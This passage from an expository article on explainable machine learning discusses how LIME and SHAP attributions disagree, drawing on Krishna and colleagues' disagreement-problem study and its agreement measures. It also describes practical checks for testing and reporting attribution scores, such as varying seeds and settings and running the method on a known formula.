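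A less stable attribution method can be more accurate. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues measured both stability and accuracy on logistic regression and naive Bayes. Of their three methods, LIME appeared to be the least robust but the closest to the true scores by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies about how they choose when methods such as LIME and SHAP give conflicting results. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top inputs, their order and their signs instead.

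Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look at the k highest-scored inputs in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of inputs that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only those that also hold the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only those that also have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

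The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of input pairs ranked in the same order, apply to any set of inputs the user chooses. For 3x₁ + x₂ at A, SHAP gives 0.3 and 1.9 and unbinned LIME gives 3 and 1. With k = 2, feature and sign agreement are perfect, but rank agreement is 0 and the rank correlation is −1. Both explanations are still exactly right, because SHAP gives the inputs' contributions and LIME gives their slopes.

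The experiments compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on data about reoffending (COMPAS), German credit applicants, news articles and photographs. Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the scores settled, and for COMPAS they used all 128 subsets, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement. Much of it is between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions. On the COMPAS models, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. Krishna and colleagues report this split without explaining it. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by distances, so the two pairs should disagree even on a linear function.

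Disagreement varied widely. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For news articles, Kernel SHAP's correlation with the other methods was between 0.2 and 0.4, and for single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The median below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to this study is therefore a poor summary, and Krishna and colleagues report their results by dataset and pair of methods. In *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier comparison on language tasks, LIME, two forms of SHAP and three other methods mostly did not agree with one another.

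Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements where it was an option. The reasons they often gave were the method's theory, how recent it was, or that the result matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a risky criterion, because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model will often look wrong.

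According to the paper's introduction and conclusion, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two used measures of fidelity. The finding is plausible, but the percentage could be very different for practitioners in general.

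*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This changes the function being explained, and agreement would still not show that the scores measure what the user wants to know. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study had a better approach, which was to choose a method based on whether the aim was to compare a case with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour near that case.

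### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to repeat an explanation with five or ten seeds and report the spread next to each score. Two inputs whose scores differ by less than the spread should count as tied. To measure the effect of another change, such as binning an input, it is better to use the same seed before and after, as Patel did, and to report the spread between seeds separately.

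The settings need to vary too, because rerunning with the same ones doesn't reveal errors that every run shares. For SHAP, this means drawing several background samples. For LIME, it means trying different bandwidths and numbers of bins, and switching binning off. An input whose attribution keeps its sign and rough rank across these settings is a safer basis for a conclusion.

Some figures the software reports are less reassuring than they look. SHAP values that add up correctly show only that the calculation ran properly. In Patel's experiment, the sums were correct to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations, including those with binned ages. LIME reports how much of the model's variation its surrogate reproduces. A low value is a warning, and Patel's median was only 0.545, but it stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, even where the age scores had clearly changed.

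A more demanding check is to replace the model with a formula and keep the same background data and settings. An analyst of the income data could explain a function that adds three times a person's age to their weekly working hours. For age, marginal SHAP should return three times the difference between the person's age and the average age, and unbinned LIME should return a slope of 3 per year. If the software returns something else, its scores for the forest don't measure what the analyst thinks they measure.

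Running the model on changed inputs answers a specific question more directly. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, used two scores based on such tests to check LIME and SHAP rankings for models that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. An input's necessity is the share of changes to that input alone that alter the predicted class. Its sufficiency is the share of cases from the other class that switch class when given the input's value. In some cases the inputs that LIME or SHAP ranked highest were not the most necessary or sufficient. The scores are averages over many cases, so they can't show whether a particular explanation is wrong. Changing one input at a time also misses inputs that can substitute for each other. Under the lending rule, an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor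 would still be approved after losing either one, so both inputs would have a necessity of 0.

Readers of an explanation usually can't run any of these checks, so they depend on what its author reports. Sarpong and Commey argue that a score has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They trace these assumptions to five choices: the value function, the reference that the prediction is compared with, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbed samples, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. SHAP users mainly need to report the value function and the background data, while LIME users mainly need to report how the software draws and weights its samples. The path matters for integrated gradients, and the rule for passing credit back matters for methods specific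 to neural networks.

The report should also include the number of samples and the spread between seeds, because none of the five choices covers random error. Fully described, Patel's SHAP scores are marginal SHAP values for the predicted probability of earning more than $50,000, measured against 40 training rows and estimated from 1,500 subsets, with a typical difference of 0.0003 between reruns for age. A full description would also include whether the forest received exact ages or bin midpoints.
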